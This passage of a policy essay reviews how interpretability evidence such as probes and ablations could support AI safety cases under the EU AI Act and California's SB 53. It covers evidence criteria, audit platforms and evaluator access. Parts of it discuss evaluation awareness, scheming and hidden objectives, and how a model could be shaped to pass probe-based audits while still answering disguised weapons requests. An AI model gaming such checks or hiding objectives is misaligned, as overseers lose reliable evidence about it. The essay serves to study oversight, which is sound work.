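The pilot checks reproducibility most directly, but reproducibility offers little protection against a wrong label. The probe for evaluation awareness that turned out to detect exam formatting would probably score 98.8% in any laboratory that repeated the experiment. Seth and Sankarapu accept that a probe's result can be reproduced even when the explanation is wrong. Lee, Liu and colleagues cite a related failure that bears on the pilot's own example. Researchers found a refusal feature using chat-format text, but it did not carry over to ordinary web text. A verifier who tests refusals should therefore vary the format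 of the requests.

Lee, Zhu and colleagues require evidence in safety cases, including mechanistic evidence, to meet five quality criteria. They reviewed 112 studies and found that many proposed safety cases did not specify such criteria. The table applies the five criteria to the warehouse vehicle and the pilot.

| Criterion | Question about the warehouse probe | What the pilot requires |
|---|---|---|
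| Independence | Did anyone outside the company label the recordings and write the analysis code? | The verifier controls the test data but runs the developer's code |
| Coverage | Do the recordings include every light level, load and posture in the claim? | A stated context, but no list of conditions |
| Recency | Did researchers test the version now in the vehicle? | No rule for repeating the work after an update |
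| Reproducibility | Do other researchers get the same result? | Reproduction in a sealed environment |
| Representativeness | Do the recordings resemble real shifts? | Left to the verifier's choice of data |

The first row matters most. Running the developer's code can expose a false report, but it repeats any mistake in the experiment's design. A verifier that also wrote its own probe would be more likely to find such a mistake.

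### Continuous review of interpretability claims

Peer review does not reliably catch such mistakes either. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory explanations of the same behaviour in a neural network. A third study later found that both were partly right, but differences in method had made them impossible to compare. A regulator who had read only one of the first two studies would have had no reason to doubt it.

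Lan and colleagues want a shared platform where researchers keep reviewing findings after publication. It would collect the replications, negative results and small corrections that are now often scattered across forums and chat servers. Experts would turn recurring lessons into guidelines, such as running every method on a random model or reporting results from several sets of prompts. Medicine has a comparable system, GRADE, which rates the certainty of clinical evidence.

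The platform would also record what each claim depends on and use this to score it. Suppose the claim that the warehouse vehicle brakes because of its internal representation of a person's position depends on labels from floor sensors. If someone discovers that the sensors were half a metre out, the platform would mark that claim and every other claim that used the same labels as doubtful, and alert the people following them. This would suit safety cases because a defeater for one experiment can affect several branches of an argument.

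Lan and colleagues have not yet recruited the users their platform needs, and they say nobody should adopt or trust such an audit system until it has been tested and refined in practice. Even a successful platform would be better at assessing methods than findings about a particular commercial model, since outsiders cannot rerun an experiment without access to the model's activations. A reviewer with a deadline for deciding whether to approve a model also needs a verdict on the current evidence, even though the score may change later.

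### When a simplified account is true enough

Every account of a mechanism leaves something out, so no standard can demand complete accuracy. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) takes up the idea of a "felicitous falsehood", a deliberate simplification that improves understanding by bringing out what matters. It proposes that a safety case should identify its simplifications and justify each one as true enough for the decision at hand.

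The rule that the warehouse vehicle brakes when a person is within its stopping distance could be a simplification of this kind. The network's many calculations only approximate it. Suppose that in every test the vehicle starts to brake within 20 centimetres of the point the rule predicts. The rule is then true enough for a manufacturer that allows a safety margin of half a metre, but not for one that allows 10 centimetres. The average error would not be enough to judge this, because the vehicle could be 5 centimetres out in most aisles and a metre out in one.

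Similarly, "Othello-GPT tracks the board" may be true enough for ordinary positions but not for rare ones.

Barrett and colleagues tried their method on a fictional company that wants an AI coding agent to write software for robots working alongside people. They examined four simplifications from DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, including the assumption that human stealth can stand in for AI stealth. None qualified as true enough. Three lacked sufficient evidence and became defeaters, and the company's revised case no longer relied on the fourth. The trial did not test any account of a network's internals, so it does not show how often such accounts would qualify. But it suggests that simplifications in a safety case are worth searching for deliberately, because they are easy to mistake for established facts.

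Under this method, the person making the decision also records, for each part of the case, whether she understands it and whether her decision depends on it. An inspector who cannot follow a patching experiment need do nothing further if her decision doesn't depend on the result. If it does, she must learn enough to judge the experiment, give reasons for trusting someone who can, or withhold approval. The team has designed tests of this kind of understanding but has not yet tried them.

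Stanford Law School's *World Models and the Validity of the Learned Environment* likewise ties the required evidence to the intended use, not to the type of model. It is about learned simulators, but some of its demands also suit internal representations. A developer should establish where the representation stops being reliable and keep a time-stamped record of what the system perceived, what state it inferred and what it did. After a near miss in the warehouse, this record could help an investigator find out whether the vehicle got the worker's position wrong or located her correctly but failed to brake.

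### What the law asks for

Article 55 of the EU AI Act imposes extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the European Commission describes as a small number of the most advanced models. These developers can demonstrate compliance by following a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers the code's safety chapter the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects them to test their models. The rules took effect in August 2025. Enforcement, including requests for access to models, begins on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

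The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) calls for model evaluations that are at least state of the art. It lists benchmarks, red-teaming, simulations and model organisms as examples, but not probes or interventions on activations. A developer could still add internal evidence, since the list only gives examples. Developers define their own measurable risk tiers and must explain why these tiers ensure that the risk is acceptable.

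Before releasing a model, the developer must send the EU's AI Office a detailed justification for accepting the risks. It must include the safety margin and the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. This is close to a safety case with stated operating conditions. The developer must also provide at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more if the AI Office asks. Five samples help an official see what a test involves, but even if all five outputs are good, the failure rate could still be as high as 45% (at 95% confidence).

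California's SB 53, from September 2025, relies on disclosure. As Seth and Sankarapu describe it, developers must report how they assess catastrophic risks and must report critical incidents within 15 days. The law does not require an outside audit before release, unlike SB 1047, an earlier bill that the governor vetoed.

Seth and Sankarapu argue that SB 53 presumes developers can establish properties such as the absence of hidden objectives, which nobody can verify from documents and behavioural tests alone. That reads a good deal into the law, since a duty to describe a risk assessment doesn't require developers to prove its conclusion. They acknowledge that lawmakers may have regulated the process because they knew nobody could verify the outcome. Developers can use probes and interventions to strengthen their account under either law, but neither law appears to specify how good this evidence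 must be.

### What outside evaluators can see

The code of practice goes further on access than on evidence. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), developers should normally have independent evaluators assess their models for systemic risk and give those evaluators adequate access, for example to activations, gradients (which show how small internal changes would affect the output), written reasoning and the model version with the fewest safety restrictions. A developer can skip the outside assessment if it has shown that the model is comparably safe to another, or cannot find suitable evaluators after reasonable efforts.

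In practice, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, evaluators often receive limited access to the model, limited information and little time. They add that the code calls for "appropriate" access without defining the term.

For monitoring after release, the code lists access to the model's most capable released version, a version with the fewest safety restrictions, and the model's written reasoning. It does not list access to activations. The code protects evaluators from retaliation if they follow its rules, and a developer cannot normally delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days.

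Seth and Sankarapu describe what four leading evaluators usually receive under voluntary agreements with developers.

| Evaluator | Main work | Usual access |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Capability tests and red-teaming on more than 30 models | The model's behaviour, with some internal access to a subset of models |
| METR | Long tasks that models carry out on their own | The model's behaviour, under confidentiality agreements |
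| Apollo Research | Tests for scheming and deception | The model's behaviour and supporting documents |
| FAR.AI | Attacks on safeguards | The model's behaviour, with targeted further access |

These organisations are mostly American or British, so Seth and Sankarapu worry that few other countries could check claims made under their own laws.

A verifier's access determines which steps of the argument it can check. Saved activations are enough to train a probe. Testing whether the model uses the information the probe finds also requires changing activations during a run, and finding out what safety training contributed requires an earlier version of the model. An inspector of the warehouse vehicle could get most of what she needs by borrowing one computer and recording her own video in the aisles, but a verifier of a frontier model depends on the developer for nearly all of it.

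### Would a formal standard make weak evidence look strong?

Seth and Sankarapu hope that by 2028 a developer's submission under Article 55 could include a machine-readable certificate from a 72-hour audit. It would give the probe's AUROC, the size of the ablation effect and a code identifying the sealed environment. None of these is a failure rate in deployment, but a busy official might still take the certificate as proof that the model is safe. Lan and colleagues warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour, and they want guidelines to be only one of several considerations.

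A standard also gives developers a reason to train their models to pass it. Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge that a developer could produce an easily probed representation or a neatly isolated mechanism that isn't responsible for the model's safety-relevant behavior in deployment. They reply that three different kinds of evidence are harder to fake together than one, and that designers of any future standard should test how easily developers could game it.

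This reply is only partly convincing, because a developer might not have to fake anything. Suppose it trains a model so that one component triggers the refusal of every plainly worded weapons request. A probe can read that component, ablating it stops the refusals, and it emerged during safety training. All three results are real, but the model may still answer disguised requests that never activate the component. Confining the refusal mechanism to one component would also make it easier to disable, and Seth and Sankarapu note that methods for auditing such a mechanism could help an attacker find and disable it.

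A verifier could make this kind of training less rewarding by keeping its test cases secret and including disguised requests. It could also choose the layers and the type of probe only after the developer has handed over the finished model. The pilot would have to change to allow this, since its verifier runs the developer's code.

The worry about false authority justifies limiting what a certificate says, but not doing without a standard. Developers already cite internal findings in their risk reports and decide for themselves what counts as a good result. A common protocol would at least make failures public. Seth and Sankarapu propose a voluntary pilot that explicitly reports uncertainty, which suits the current state of the methods. Before a regulator gives a pass any legal weight, it should ask for evidence that models that pass misbehave less often in deployment than those that fail.
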